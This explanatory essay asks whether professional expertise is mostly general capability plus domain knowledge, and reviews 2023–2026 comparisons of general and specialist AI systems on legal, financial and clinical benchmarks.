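# Whether Professional Expertise Is Mostly General Capability Plus Domain Knowledge

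## What does the claim say, and what would count against it?

Professional expertise is the ability to do the work of a trained occupation, such as medicine, law or accountancy, to the standard that its members expect of one another. A good doctor reasons well and has read a great deal, but also has years of practice and a feel for how a particular hospital runs. Psychologists and economists have long argued about how much each of these contributes to expertise. In the last few years, general-purpose AI models have provided a new kind of evidence, because they now do parts of the same work without having been junior doctors or law firm trainees.

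So far, general-purpose AI models have kept catching up with systems built for single professions. *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) reports that three general models did better than OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, two assistants that many doctors use at work. The version published in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026 used newer models and had the same result on three measures, according to Spichak's *Generalist Versus Specialist* (2026). Harvey (2025), a company that sells AI software to law firms, added other developers' general models to its product and reported that seven models now outscored its original system on a benchmark that Harvey created.

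People draw very different conclusions from this. Axios (2026) pointed out that OpenEvidence and its peers had a possible defence against companies like OpenAI only as long as specialised models were better. Marginal Revolution's blog post *General-purpose large language models outperform specialized clinical AI tools on medical benchmarks* (2026) called the medical result no surprise at all, and said the same point is a big reason the grant programme Emergent Ventures quickly rejects a fairly large number of proposals. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues for specialised systems, with AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as its main example. Marzyeh Ghassemi, an MIT researcher whom Spichak interviewed, thinks that general models often outperform specialised ones once they are large enough to take in data from specialist fields.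 She may well be right, but that doesn't tell us whether they do better because they reason better or because they were trained on more medical text.

### How a general model becomes a specialist system

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. In pre-training, the first stage, developers run enormous amounts of text through the model and have it predict each next word or fragment of a word. When a prediction is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the numbers to make the right word slightly more probable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts, says this process involves billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months of computing. Predicting the next line of a court judgment or a discharge letter requires some knowledge of law or medicine, so even a model that wasn't designed for a profession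 has absorbed much of what the professions publish.

Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of material. Developers may show the model examples from one field, such as a large collection of radiological images, or reward good answers and penalise bad ones. Both methods change the numbers inside the model. In retrieval, software searches a collection of documents and adds the relevant pages to the model's input before it answers, without changing those numbers.

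A specialist system is one trained, adapted or equipped for a single profession or task, through fine-tuning, retrieval, custom software or a mix of these. Many are built on a general model, called the base model. MedGemma is a medical version of Google's open model Gemma, and Harvey runs on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Comparisons are therefore usually between an older or smaller general model with professional additions and a newer or larger one without them. If the newer or larger model wins, the additions may have been useless, or they may have helped, but less than the better base model did.

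### Performance as four ingredients

Write the quality of a piece of professional work, P, as a function of four things:

P = f(G, D, T, I)

G is general capability, the ability to reason, learn and follow instructions that carries over from one field to another. D is domain knowledge: the published facts, rules and standard methods of a field, which anyone can look up. T covers tacit knowledge, which is what practitioners can do or recognise without fully putting it into words, together with procedural knowledge, which is knowing how to carry out a task as opposed to knowing facts about it. I is institutional knowledge, meaning how one hospital, firm, court or team works, and it is of little use elsewhere. (For human workers one would add motivation, as personnel psychologists do in similar formulas.)

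The general-capability view is that T and I add little once G and D are held constant. On this view, two practitioners with equal ability and equal book knowledge will do about equally good work, whatever else one of them has learned over the years. The specialised-expertise view is that the quality of their work can differ greatly, and that general capability does not replace what the weaker one lacks.

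T and I could add little in at least two ways. They might hardly affect the work, or they might affect it a good deal but be so easy to acquire that anyone with high G and D has them within weeks. In the second case, people who are otherwise equal would rarely differ in them for long. The distinction may not matter to someone forecasting automation ten years out, but it will matter to a hospital that has to operate during those weeks.

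Every practising surgeon has plenty of tacit skill, so differences in it may explain little of the difference between surgeons, even if nobody could operate without it. An AI system might have almost none. A study of human professionals in which tacit skill explains little of the variation is therefore weak evidence that such a system would do well.

### Adding or multiplying

In the additive version of the view, ability and knowledge contribute separately to performance, roughly P = aG + bD, so a clever newcomer who knows nothing of the field does a middling job. In the multiplicative version, roughly P = G × D, each is worth little without the other, so the newcomer fails. Suppose both are measured from 0 to 1, and someone has ability 0.9 and knowledge 0.1. Their performance is 0.5 if we average the two and 0.09 if we multiply them. If they study until their knowledge reaches 0.6, the average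 rises by 0.25, as it would for anyone who learned as much. The product rises by 0.45, compared with only 0.15 for someone with ability 0.3 who learned the same amount.

Psychologists have looked for these patterns, mostly in small tasks. Hahn and Kellogg (2018), in *Understanding How Working Memory Capacity and Domain-Specific Knowledge Influence Memory Performance*, had 70 students watch two half-innings of baseball and retell them, once while also holding strings of digits in mind. Knowledge of baseball and working memory (the capacity to hold and handle information for a short time, which is related to general ability but narrower) each went with better recall, and the two effects added up, though retelling a baseball game is very different from professional work such as advising a client. Earlier results cited in the paper differ. In one baseball study, the people with the most working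 memory also gained the most from knowledge, which is the multiplicative pattern. Among geologists mapping bedrock, spatial ability mattered only for those who knew less geology. This fits neither pattern, because knowledge seems to have taken the place of ability. The geology result may be unusual, since Hambrick and Meinz, in *Limits on the Predictive Power of Domain-Specific Experience and Knowledge*, found that working memory predicts performance in complex tasks even among people with a lot of experience.

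Some of the disagreement may come from how tests are scored. A test that gives a point per item lets strength in one ingredient make up for weakness in another, so its scores will tend to look additive. Real work often has steps that must all succeed. Harvey calculates that in a three-step task with 80% success at each step, only about half of the work gets done. If one step requires reasoning, another knowledge of a statute and another familiarity with a judge's habits, a system that can't do one of them fails the task. This is awkward for the general-capability view, because if performance is a product of four terms, a missing T or I lowers the result however high G and D are.

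### A contract dispute in an unfamiliar county

Suppose a Chicago lawyer has a client whose supplier has stopped delivering. The supplier is in a rural county at the other end of Illinois, and the lawyer has never appeared in that county's court.

The lawyer uses general capability to read the contract and two years of emails, see which facts matter and notice the clause that hurts the client. Domain knowledge includes the state's contract law and its Code of Civil Procedure. It also includes the county's local rules and the judge's standing orders, which apply in only one place but which anyone can read. In the Illinois State Bar Association's *Tips for Handling Civil Cases Throughout the State of Illinois* (2026), Dennis Lynch, an injury lawyer who does about half his work outside his home county, says that a few judges he has appeared before forbid any motion for summary judgment (a request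 to decide the case without a trial) until the lawyers have held an informal conference with the judge. A lawyer who misses that order can spend hours on a motion that the judge then strikes.

The lawyer uses tacit and procedural skill to draft a demand letter that is firm but leaves room for a deal, or to notice what the client is leaving out of their story. Institutional knowledge is what locals know about this court but have never written down. Lynch reports that a hardship that would not excuse a juror in one county led to immediate dismissal in another, without anyone asking the lawyers. He advises hiring, or at least phoning, a local lawyer, then sitting in court to watch the judge handle other cases.

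The line between domain knowledge (D) and institutional knowledge (I) depends on how much an institution writes down. In *Local Rules*, Clopton and Levy (2025) describe the same layers in the US federal courts, which have 121 pages of national civil rules and thousands of local ones. When a court does not publish its local practice as rules, they argue, the variation survives in standing orders, individual judges' practices and unwritten norms that may favour the local bar. A court that codifies these practices turns institutional knowledge into domain knowledge, which makes the work easier for an outsider or an AI system.

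*Attorney Expertise, Litigant Success, and Judicial Decisionmaking*, by the political scientists Haire, Lindquist and Hartley, draws a similar distinction for appeals between mastery of the law and knowledge of the court and its process, and treats both as critical. The University of Illinois News Bureau's *Attorneys in civil courts make bigger impact working the system* summarises the sociologist Rebecca Sandefur's pooled analysis of 17 studies covering about 18,000 civil cases. She found that lawyers do far better than people who represent themselves, but that deep knowledge of the law explains little of the advantage. More of it comes from handling fairly simple procedures and from working relationships, including the way a lawyer's mere presence makes a busy court follow its own rules.

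That is weaker evidence against the general-capability view than it first appears, because Sandefur compared lawyers with lay people, mostly in common cases such as evictions, and not experienced lawyers with equally able newcomers to a court. Much of the procedure is also simple enough to write on a leaflet, and trained helpers who were not lawyers came much closer to the lawyers' results than people without help did. Local custom may also matter less than practitioners think. *Local Legal Culture and the Control of Litigation*, a study of how litigants and courts use the federal rule against baseless filings, attributes most of the variation to structural and situational factors rather than to a special local culture. The relationships are harder to reconcile with the general-capability view.

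### Four tests

**Scores in different professions should rise together.** If professional performance depends mostly on one general ability, a model that improves at law should also improve at medicine and finance. A profession whose scores stall while the others climb would count against the claim. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) analysed a public leaderboard with 12 benchmarks, four of which imitate paid professional work or work by AI agents. Among the 96 model configurations with a full set of scores, one factor accounted for 74.5% of the benchmarks' shared variance, and the work benchmarks did not form a separate factor. A plain average of the other benchmarks predicted 77% of the variation in a held-out work benchmark, and three factors predicted 81%. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) also reports that a single capability score predicts most results well, with exceptions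 such as models that are strong at coding but poor at vision and mathematics.

This supports the general-capability view, but it is not a very demanding test. The common factor in Zhu's data closely tracks release date. Newer models may be better at everything because general capability increased, or because their developers trained them on more law, medicine and coding in the same year. Zhu's benchmarks are also not divided by profession, so they cannot show whether one profession lags behind the others.

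If the claim is right, giving a general model the documents it lacks, such as the statute, the patient's record or the firm's template, should close most of the gap between it and an expert. A large gap that remained once the model had all the relevant documents would count against the claim. Fortune (2026) describes a hint of such a gap among people. With AI help, non-experts caught up with experts at planning an article but not at writing it, which the researchers attributed to the tacit knowledge behind many small judgements of tone, emphasis and audience.

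The test is hard to run fairly because some of the documents do not exist. Ethan Mollick writes in his newsletter, One Useful Thing, that unwritten rules and undocumented processes are critical in organisations. Software cannot retrieve information that was never written down. A failure caused by this missing information is still evidence for the specialised-expertise view, but an experimenter should count it separately from a failure to use the right document well.

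**The advantage of specialist training should shrink with each new base model,** because the new model's general training already covers more of what fine-tuning would have added. The findings in medicine are mixed. In *Medmarks* (2026), medical models beat their own base models on most of the health datasets, and its authors expect further gains from medical training of the best general models. In *Evaluation of Medical Vision Language Models HuluMed and MedGemma* (2026), a test on photographs of wounds, neither version of MedGemma beat the ordinary Gemma 3, and ChatGPT scored far higher than either. In *LiveMedBench* (2026), the general model GPT-5.2 scored 39.2%, well ahead of the best medical model.

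Comparing a medical model with its own base shows whether the training added anything, while comparing it with a much larger general model mainly shows that size matters. Real evidence against the general-capability view would be a gain that does not shrink when developers repeat the same specialist training on each newer base model. Even then, it would matter what the training had supplied, because published facts are consistent with the view, while a skill that no textbook contains would count against it.

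**Experts who change employer should lose little.** A surgeon or analyst who moves keeps their ability, domain knowledge and most of their tacit skill, but leaves institutional knowledge behind. A small dip in performance and a quick recovery would mean that I is small, while a large, lasting drop would mean that it is large. Movers are not a random sample, since those with the most to lose may stay. Some movers also bring colleagues with them. The test measures almost nothing about T, because tacit skill mostly moves with the expert. Lynch's practice suggests that at least one lawyer can manage the loss, but he makes up for part of it by relying on local lawyers' knowledge.

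### Exams, work and outcomes

"Expertise" can mean passing the profession's exams, producing good work or getting good outcomes for clients and patients, and much of the disagreement comes from people using different meanings. Little dispute remains about exams. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that leading models pass licensing exams in law and medicine, but it also warns of an "evaluation gap" between test results and usefulness in real settings. We would expect such a gap if T and I matter, because written exams with set answers mostly test G and D. These exams have to be fair to candidates from every hospital, so they leave out knowledge that applies at only one.

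Judging the work itself gets closer to practice. In the *Nature Medicine* study, physicians ranked answers to 100 real clinical questions for correctness, completeness, clarity and safety, without knowing which system had written each answer. Ghassemi told Spichak that such rankings favour fluent, conversational models, so even these scores may partly reflect style.

The evidence on outcomes is the thinnest. Ghassemi sees too little to say that any of these systems, general or specialist, improves patients' health. Adam Rodman, a physician who directs AI programmes at a research centre, doubts that outcomes are the right standard for OpenEvidence and UpToDate, which he regards as reference works. Outcomes also depend on the patient, the opponent and luck, so a sound brief can lose. A model could therefore do very well on medical exams without contradicting Sandefur's finding about courtrooms.

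Rousse and Scapini, writing in the *Journal of Expertise*, have another sense in mind. They write that generative AI lets novices produce things that used to take a long apprenticeship, but that somebody still has to supply judgement and answer for the result. They argue that people should not hand this part over to machines. Benchmark scores don't bear directly on that argument, because it concerns who should be responsible for the work.

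## How often have general models overtaken specialist ones in law, finance and medicine?

Nobody has drawn a fair sample of comparisons between general and specialist systems, so a win rate would mean little. Researchers, vendors and testing companies choose which comparisons to run, and a company that does badly can sometimes keep its score out of the results. The known cases do form a sequence, starting in finance.

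### Finance and medicine before 2025

In 2023 the financial data company Bloomberg trained a language model on a mixture of financial and general text. The model, BloombergGPT, had 50 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) and clearly beat earlier models on financial tasks. Li, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?*, then tested two general models from OpenAI on eight financial text datasets. They compared the results with BloombergGPT's scores, which they could take from Bloomberg's own paper for five of the datasets, and with the best small model trained only for each dataset's kind of task.

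The table shows percentages, with GPT-4's best result on each task. The last two rows show accuracy, and the others show F1 scores, which combine the share of a model's answers that are right with the share of the right answers it finds.

| Task | GPT-4 | BloombergGPT | Model trained for the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether financial news is positive or negative | 86 | 51 | 84 |
| The same, towards a particular target in news and posts | 88 | 75 | 87 |
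| The same, for tweets about a stock | 72 | no score | 72 |
| Sorting headlines about commodities | 86 | 82 | 95 |
| Finding names in financial agreements | 57 | 61 | 83 |
| Identifying how two entities in a company filing are related | 47 | no score | 56 |
| Calculating answers from financial reports | 78 | no score | 69 |
| The same, over a chain of linked questions | 76 | 43 | 61 |

GPT-4 beat BloombergGPT on four of the five tasks where both had scores, and on two of them by more than 30 points. It lost on the fifth, which was finding names in text. BloombergGPT's financial training probably doesn't explain that loss, because GPT-NeoX, an older general model, scored 61, the same as BloombergGPT.

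The small models did better against GPT-4 than BloombergGPT did, winning three of the eight tasks by 9 to 26 points. The winner at finding names was a conditional random field, a statistical method much older than large language models. It scored 83 after training on similar financial agreements and only 17 after training on general text. It had mostly learned how people label names in one kind of contract, which few people would call professional expertise.

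GPT-4 beat the small models most clearly on the calculation tasks, which are closer to what an analyst does. Its accuracy on single questions rose from 69% to 78% when it wrote out its reasoning before answering. In 2023, the best general model had overtaken the specialist systems but still trailed human experts, who scored 91%.

In medicine, the lead on MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, switched between specialist and general models three times within a year. Med-PaLM, which Google made by adapting a general model to medicine, scored about 67% in December 2022. GPT-4 scored about 81% in March 2023 without any such adaptation, and Google's Med-PaLM 2 scored 86.5% in May. In November, Nori and colleagues at Microsoft reported in *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (2023) that GPT-4 scored 90.2% with Medprompt,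 a prompting method that left the model itself unchanged.

For each exam question, Medprompt finds the most similar questions in a training set and places them in GPT-4's input as examples, along with worked reasoning that GPT-4 wrote beforehand. GPT-4 then answers the new question several times, and Medprompt uses the most common answer. It shuffles the options each time because an option's position in the list sometimes affects a model's choice.

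This cut the share of wrong answers to 9.8%, from Med-PaLM 2's 13.5%. The win wasn't quite due to general capability alone, because the method draws its examples from a stock of medical questions. But those questions are the only medical part, and Nori and colleagues also used the method on exams in fields such as law and accounting. Both sides had a stake in the result, since Google made Med-PaLM and Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor. The test was also only an exam, so the 2026 comparisons with OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI are more interesting.

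### Legal research in 2025

The evidence in law is more recent, and some of it comes from work rather than exams. *VLAIR*, a study by the AI evaluation company Vals AI, covers legal research, which means finding out what the law says on a point and which authorities support the answer. Law firms including Reed Smith and Paul Weiss supplied 200 questions on US law and reference answers. In July 2025 Vals AI put the questions to ChatGPT and three legal products, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage. Lawyers at a US firm answered the same questions within two weeks, using any research tool except generative AI.

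Other lawyers and law librarians then scored the answers without knowing where each came from. Accuracy counted for 50% of the score and the quality of the cited sources for 40%. The other 10% was for "appropriateness", meaning whether a lawyer could pass the answer straight to a colleague or client.

The four AI products scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers 69%. When the products gave a response, accuracy was 80% for both ChatGPT and the average legal product. The legal products scored 6 points higher than ChatGPT on sources. Legal Cheek's *AI beats lawyers at legal research, study finds* (2025) reports appropriateness scores of 70% for legal AI, 67% for ChatGPT and 60% for the lawyers. Under the study's weights, nearly all of the legal products' advantage over ChatGPT came from better citations, which added 2.4 points to their lead, while appropriateness added 0.3.

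That advantage seems to come from the documents each product can search. The legal products search their own databases, which according to Vals AI may hold mainly public material, while ChatGPT searches the open web. ChatGPT had the better sources in only one of the ten question types, the one that required the most recent information. Rayan Krishnan of Vals AI said in Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* that the gap in sources may continue to narrow. A good database counts as domain knowledge (D) in the formula above, so this kind of specialist lead is compatible with the general-capability view.

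The lawyers' results are harder to fit into it. They beat the AI products on four of the ten question types, which Vals AI credits to their deeper understanding of context, handling of several jurisdictions at once and judgement in pulling material together. But the AI products scored higher on 150 of the questions, by an average of 31 points, whereas the lawyers' average margin on the questions they won was 9. The lawyers had fewer zero scores than the products. Part of their deficit may come from giving short answers, which a client might well prefer but which often left out something in the reference answer.

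Artificial Lawyer adds that the lawyers had no strong incentive to keep researching and no supervising partner to send back their drafts. The products had to answer each question from one prompt, without follow-ups or the special workflows that their makers sell. Neither side was working quite as it would in a law firm, so a gap between lawyers and software in this study is less informative than the near-tie between the two kinds of software.

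Vendors could withdraw before publication, and according to Artificial Lawyer, at least one big company took part and then kept its results private. Companies rarely hide good results, so the specialist average in this near-tie might have been lower with everyone included. Vals AI also disclosed that at least one participant was a customer.

### Singapore

One benchmark on Singapore law seems to show a much wider gap. *Found a benchmark report on GPT sol, Harvey and Lucio AI*, an anonymous post on the forum Legally India, reports scores of 39.2% for OpenAI's general model GPT-5.6 Sol, 27.5% for the legal product Lucio and 7.8% for Harvey. LawNet AI, a local legal product, scored about the same as Harvey. General search tools such as Perplexity scored between Lucio and Harvey.

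I-don't-know-who-graded-it numbers like these deserve little weight.

The poster did not explain who wrote the questions, how the answers were marked or which version of Harvey was tested. They also described LawNet AI as a tool nobody has heard of, although Lee (2025) reports in *AI-powered search engine to help Singapore lawyers with legal research* that LawNet has about 10,000 subscribers, more than three-quarters of Singapore's private lawyers. Even if the scores are right, they don't show a simple pattern, because one specialist product beat several general tools.

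A separate benchmark, SG-LegalClarify, has a clearer origin. Sehwag (2026), in *Scale and Singapore's IMDA Advance AI Evaluation with New Legal Reasoning Benchmark*, describes how the company Scale AI and a Singapore government agency tested 19 AI models on 1,860 scenarios written by qualified lawyers. Sehwag reports no scores for legal products, so the results can't show whether those products are ahead of general models. The best model met 69.8% of the mandatory criteria without web search and 77.8% with it. Even with search, the models stated only 56.5% of the legal rules that applied. These results leave room for a good local product to do better, which makes the very low scores in the forum post more surprising, since LawNet AI should be good at knowing the local rules.

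### Harvey's return to training

In 2024 OpenAI built a custom model for the legal AI company Harvey by training on US case law. According to OpenAI, lawyers who compared the answers preferred the custom model to GPT-4 97% of the time. A year later, Harvey reported that seven models outscored its original system on BigLaw Bench, its own test of legal tasks. By July 2026, scores on that test had little room left to rise. Harvey (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.7%, one point more than the previous model. On Harvey's newer, harder test, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 2.5%.

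The newer test is the Legal Agent Benchmark (LAB), which has more than 1,200 tasks in 24 areas of practice. According to Harvey, an AI agent, meaning a model that can use tools over many steps, receives the client's files and a short instruction like one a partner might send to a junior. The legal issues are scattered across several documents. The agent produces a finished memo, contract or spreadsheet. Other language models then check the work against pass-or-fail criteria that lawyers wrote, about 50 per task on average.

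The all-pass rate is the share of tasks in which the work meets every criterion. This standard is severe, since a model that met each of 50 criteria with a probability of 96.3% would complete only about 15% of tasks (0.963^50) if its misses were independent. Fireworks AI, which sells model training and hosting, defends the rule by arguing that a report that catches eight of ten risks in a deal is incomplete, not 80% useful. That argument is fair for missed risks but less convincing for formatting, which the criteria also cover. It is also weaker because someone at a law firm would normally review a junior's draft before it went out.

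Fireworks AI used a 100-task subset of LAB to test whether training could help a cheaper model. It ran Kimi K2.6, an open-weight general model from China, on LAB tasks and fine-tuned it on the runs whose work met the criteria. After fine-tuning, Kimi fully passed 15 tasks, up from 11. Claude Opus 4.7, a general model from Anthropic, passed 14. The whole run cost $84 with the fine-tuned model and $954 with Opus.

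A lead of one task amounts to a tie, because chance alone can easily move a score on 100 tasks by three or four points. Little of the saving comes from legal training, since the untrained Kimi K2.6 cost $75. In the same experiment, another open model, GLM 5.1, passed 18 tasks for $368 with no extra training when it could consult Opus at difficult points. Occasional help from a stronger general model therefore worked at least as well as specialising a weaker one.

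Later in 2026 Harvey and Fireworks AI trained Tenet, a legal model based on the newer Kimi K3. They used reinforcement learning on about 1,750 practice tasks built like those in LAB. A second model scored each attempt, and an algorithm made the better attempts more likely. Training took two months on roughly 150 processors and used no customer data. Fireworks AI reports an all-pass rate of 19.7% for Tenet and 10.8% for Kimi K3, at almost the same cost per task.

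Tenet improved at long tasks with files and tools but stayed about level with Kimi K3 on tests of legal knowledge. The base model apparently had enough legal knowledge already but lacked skill at turning it into finished work. That skill would be procedural knowledge, part of T in the formula, and this result supports the specialised-expertise view better than anything else in this sequence. However, Harvey attributes the improvement to more detailed answers and better citations, and part of it may reflect skill at satisfying this style of marking.

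Tenet outscored Kimi K3 on two tests it had not trained for, which suggests that it learned something beyond the marking scheme. On corporate law tasks from the company Mercor, Tenet scored 74.0%, against a published 58.8% for Kimi K3. But Harvey ran Tenet in its own harness, the software that supplies a model with files and tools, and Kimi K3 scored 67.5% in the same harness. More than half of the apparent gain therefore came from the software. A contract negotiation test gives a cleaner comparison, because Harvey ran it in the standard harness of the test's maker, Crosby. Tenet scored 55.5% and Kimi K3 49.3%, a gain of about 6 points, which is similar to the gain on the Mercor tasks when both models used Harvey's harness.

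The LAB comparison is also a little uneven. Harvey ran Tenet with an added tool for declaring a task finished, while Kimi K3's score came from Vals AI. The rise from 9.3% to 11.3% on LAB's contract tasks equals one task out of 50.

### The standings in late 2026

General models fail most LAB tasks too. Zhang, Esposito and Yang (2026), in *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work*, report that the leading model in an October evaluation by Vals AI fully passed only about a quarter of them. (The three work for micro1, which produces its own legal benchmarks.) Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026), dated 30 October, ranks Google's Gemini 4 Argon first with 27.1%, followed by Muse Spark Open with 25.0%. Kimi K3 scored 12.9%. Tenet is not on the list, and its score of 19.7% is not strictly comparable because Vals AI had revised the test, but the best general models have probably overtaken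 it.

Scores from different testers shouldn't be mixed. Fireworks AI reported that GPT-5.5 passed 11% of tasks, while Harvey reported 2.5% for the model's successor. Under all-pass marking, where a task counts only if every criterion is met, a small difference in criteria met can produce a large difference in tasks completed. In the October results, Gemini 4 Argon met 96.3% of the criteria and Kimi K3 met 93.5%, but Gemini completed twice as many tasks.

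The models' ranking on LAB fits poorly with the idea that one general ability explains everything. Vals AI reports that MiMo V2.6 Flash scored 13.3%, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 at 9.2% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 7.1%. MiMo cost nine cents per task, while Opus cost more than $21. Some developers, but not others, may have trained their general models on LAB's public tasks or similar work. If so, part of what looks like general progress comes from specialist training.

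The ranking is more predictable on older tests of legal reasoning. In October 2026, general models held the top places on Vals AI's leaderboard for *LegalBench*, a collection of short legal tasks. Claude Fable 5 led with 88.6%. A model listed as GLM Legal was 15th with 86.2%, at less than a hundredth of the leader's listed price.

Specially trained models still lead in some narrower jobs, such as due diligence, in which lawyers search a company's documents for problems before a merger. Harvey reports that no ordinary set-up met more than 43.8% of the criteria on its diligence tasks, which can involve tens of millions of words. GLM-5.2, a general model, met 46.1% with software that let it hand parts of the search to helper agents, and 60.1% after it was trained using that software. A trained model also beat the strongest rivals at extracting facts from thousands of documents into a table,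 by 3.6 points on answers and 12.1 on citations, at about a tenth of the cost. These figures all come from Harvey, which sells this kind of work.

Excluding the Singapore post, every clear loss by a specialist system in this sequence was to a general model other than its own base model, usually a larger or newer one. That is a good reason for a hospital or law firm not to stay with an ageing specialist product.

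| Specialist system | General rival | Date | Margin | Who ran the test | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BloombergGPT | GPT-4 | 2023 | GPT-4 ahead on 4 of 5 tasks, by 4 to 35 points | Li and colleagues; Bloomberg for its own model | Li and colleagues suggested GPT-4 as the first choice for financial text |
| Small models for single financial tasks | GPT-4 | 2023 | Specialists ahead on 3 of 8 tasks, by 9 to 26 points | Li and colleagues, partly with published scores | Li and colleagues called for better general models on such tasks |
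| Med-PaLM 2 | GPT-4 with Medprompt | 2023 | GPT-4 ahead by 3.7 points | Microsoft; Google for its own model | Newer general models beat two clinical assistants in 2026 |
| Harvey's case law model | GPT-4 | 2024 | Lawyers preferred the specialist 97% of the time | OpenAI and Harvey | Harvey later added general models from other developers |
| Harvey's original system | Seven newer models | 2025 | All seven ahead | Harvey | Harvey returned to training in 2026 |
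| Alexi, Counsel Stack, Midpage | ChatGPT | July 2025 | Equal accuracy; specialists 6 points ahead on sources | Vals AI | Vals AI's Krishnan thought the gap in sources might narrow |
| Lucio and Harvey, on Singapore law | GPT-5.6 Sol | 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol ahead by 12 and 31 points | Unclear; reported by Guest | No known rerun |
| Fine-tuned Kimi K2.6 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 2026 | Specialist ahead by 1 task in 100, at a eleventh of the cost | Fireworks AI | Harvey and Fireworks AI trained Tenet |
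| Tenet | Kimi K3, its base model | 2026 | Specialist ahead by 8.9 points | Harvey; Vals AI for the base model | General models reached 27% on a revised version of the test |
| GLM-5.2 trained for due diligence | Best ordinary set-up | 2026 | Specialist ahead by 16 points | Harvey | Harvey plans a technical report |

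## Why do the 2026 comparisons of clinical AI tools disagree?

In June 2026, two groups of researchers released studies in which physicians judged answers from clinical AI tools and general models without knowing which system had written them. One group found that the general models were better, and the other found that OpenEvidence was. Both used questions that doctors had asked at work.

### The hospital's questions

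Vishwanath and colleagues at NYU Langone Health, a New York hospital system, ran three tests on three general models (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) and two clinical tools (OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI). On 500 exam questions from MedQA, the general models scored between 90.2% and 97.4%, and the clinical tools between 88.4% and 89.6%. The weakest general model beat the better clinical tool by about three questions. The general models also scored higher on 500 prompts from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of health conversations with physician-written grading criteria for each answer, and GPT-5.2 came first.

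The third test used 100 questions that clinicians had put to the hospital's private version of GPT. Twelve physicians, three to each answer, rated the answers from 1 to 4 on correctness, completeness, safety and clarity. Gemini averaged 3.62, GPT 3.54 and Claude 3.52. The free AI summaries in Google's search results averaged 3.27, slightly above OpenEvidence at 3.24 and UpToDate at 3.17.

The systems differed most on clarity and least on correctness, and they did not differ significantly in how often raters flagged harmful content or hallucinations (invented facts). OpenEvidence averaged only 2.84 for clarity, which led Vishwanath and colleagues to suggest that its weakness was communication rather than knowledge. Poor clarity probably explains only part of its lower overall score. If the overall score is a plain average of the four measures, raising OpenEvidence's clarity to the level of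 its other scores would close about half of the gap with Claude and a third of the gap with Gemini.

Raters could also leave notes on answers they scored poorly. The *Peer Review File*, which the journal published with the paper, sorts these notes by type of error. OpenEvidence drew 13 of the 18 complaints about disorganised answers. It also drew 12 about missing safety-critical information, compared with two to four for each general model.

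UpToDate's problem was that it refused to answer 19% of the questions, while OpenEvidence and the general models refused 1% to 3%. The notes on the answers it did give contain 20 complaints, about as many as for GPT-5.2 (21) and Claude (19). If every refusal scored 1 on all measures, UpToDate averaged about 3.7 on the questions it answered, level with the best general model. A refusal doesn't show that the system lacked the medical knowledge, although a doctor who gets no answer has good reason to be annoyed.

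The 12 physicians often disagreed about individual answers, though usually by a single point. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on which 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement, was 0.10 to 0.20. The ranking is more reliable than the individual ratings because each physician rated about 150 answers, which averages out much of the noise, and all 12 placed the general models above the clinical tools. Averaging would not remove a preference that all 12 shared, such as the liking for fluent prose that Ghassemi suspects.

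### OpenEvidence's questions

*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) compared answers from OpenEvidence, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 to 620 questions that doctors had submitted to OpenEvidence during one week in June. The judges were 149 physicians from 36 states, each matched to questions in their own specialty. They saw two answers side by side and, on each of five measures, chose the better one or called it a tie.

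The main result is a *win difference*, wins minus losses divided by all comparisons, including ties. It runs from −100% for a system that always loses to 100% for one that always wins. On accuracy, OpenEvidence had a win difference of 24.7 points, Claude −1.5, Gemini −2.1 and GPT-5.5 −21.1. OpenEvidence also led on the other four measures, and its lead was largest on source quality, where its win difference was 38.8 points.

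The win difference of 24.7 points comes from physicians' comparisons of answers, so it does not mean that OpenEvidence was right 25% more often. Physicians found OpenEvidence more accurate than GPT-5.5 in 45% of comparisons and less accurate in 15%, and saw no difference in the other 40%. If only "much better" counts as a win, OpenEvidence's accuracy lead falls to 9.6 points.

OpenEvidence was closely involved in the study. Palmer (2026), in *Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm. Should doctors trust them?*, reports that the company approached the researchers three days after the NYU paper came out. It helped plan the data collection, supplied the questions, emailed 12,000 physicians and paid those who took part. Only 149 of the 12,000 (1.2%) completed the evaluation. The company could therefore have influenced the data, but it had little opportunity to influence the analysis, because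 the team had fixed the analysis in advance and Feng ran it without knowing which system was which. None of the authors is affiliated with the company.

Few people replied, and fans of OpenEvidence may have been more likely to respond. About half of the raters had an OpenEvidence account. The accuracy win difference for OpenEvidence was 33.8 points among these raters and 22.6 points among those without an account. Familiarity may have helped OpenEvidence, but raters without an account also preferred its answers.

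Individual judgements were noisy here too. Weighted kappa, another measure of agreement, where 0 means no better than chance, was 0.23 to 0.38 on four criteria and 0.09 on how easy an answer was to verify. Feng and colleagues call most of these values moderate to high, which overstates the agreement.

| | Vishwanath and colleagues | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the real questions | A hospital's GPT service | OpenEvidence |
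| Number of questions | 100 | 620 |
| Raters | 12 physicians, no known matching by specialty | 149 physicians, matched by specialty |
| Method | Each answer scored from 1 to 4 | Two answers compared |
| Measures | Correctness, completeness, safety, clarity | Accuracy, completeness, clinical utility, source quality, verifiability |
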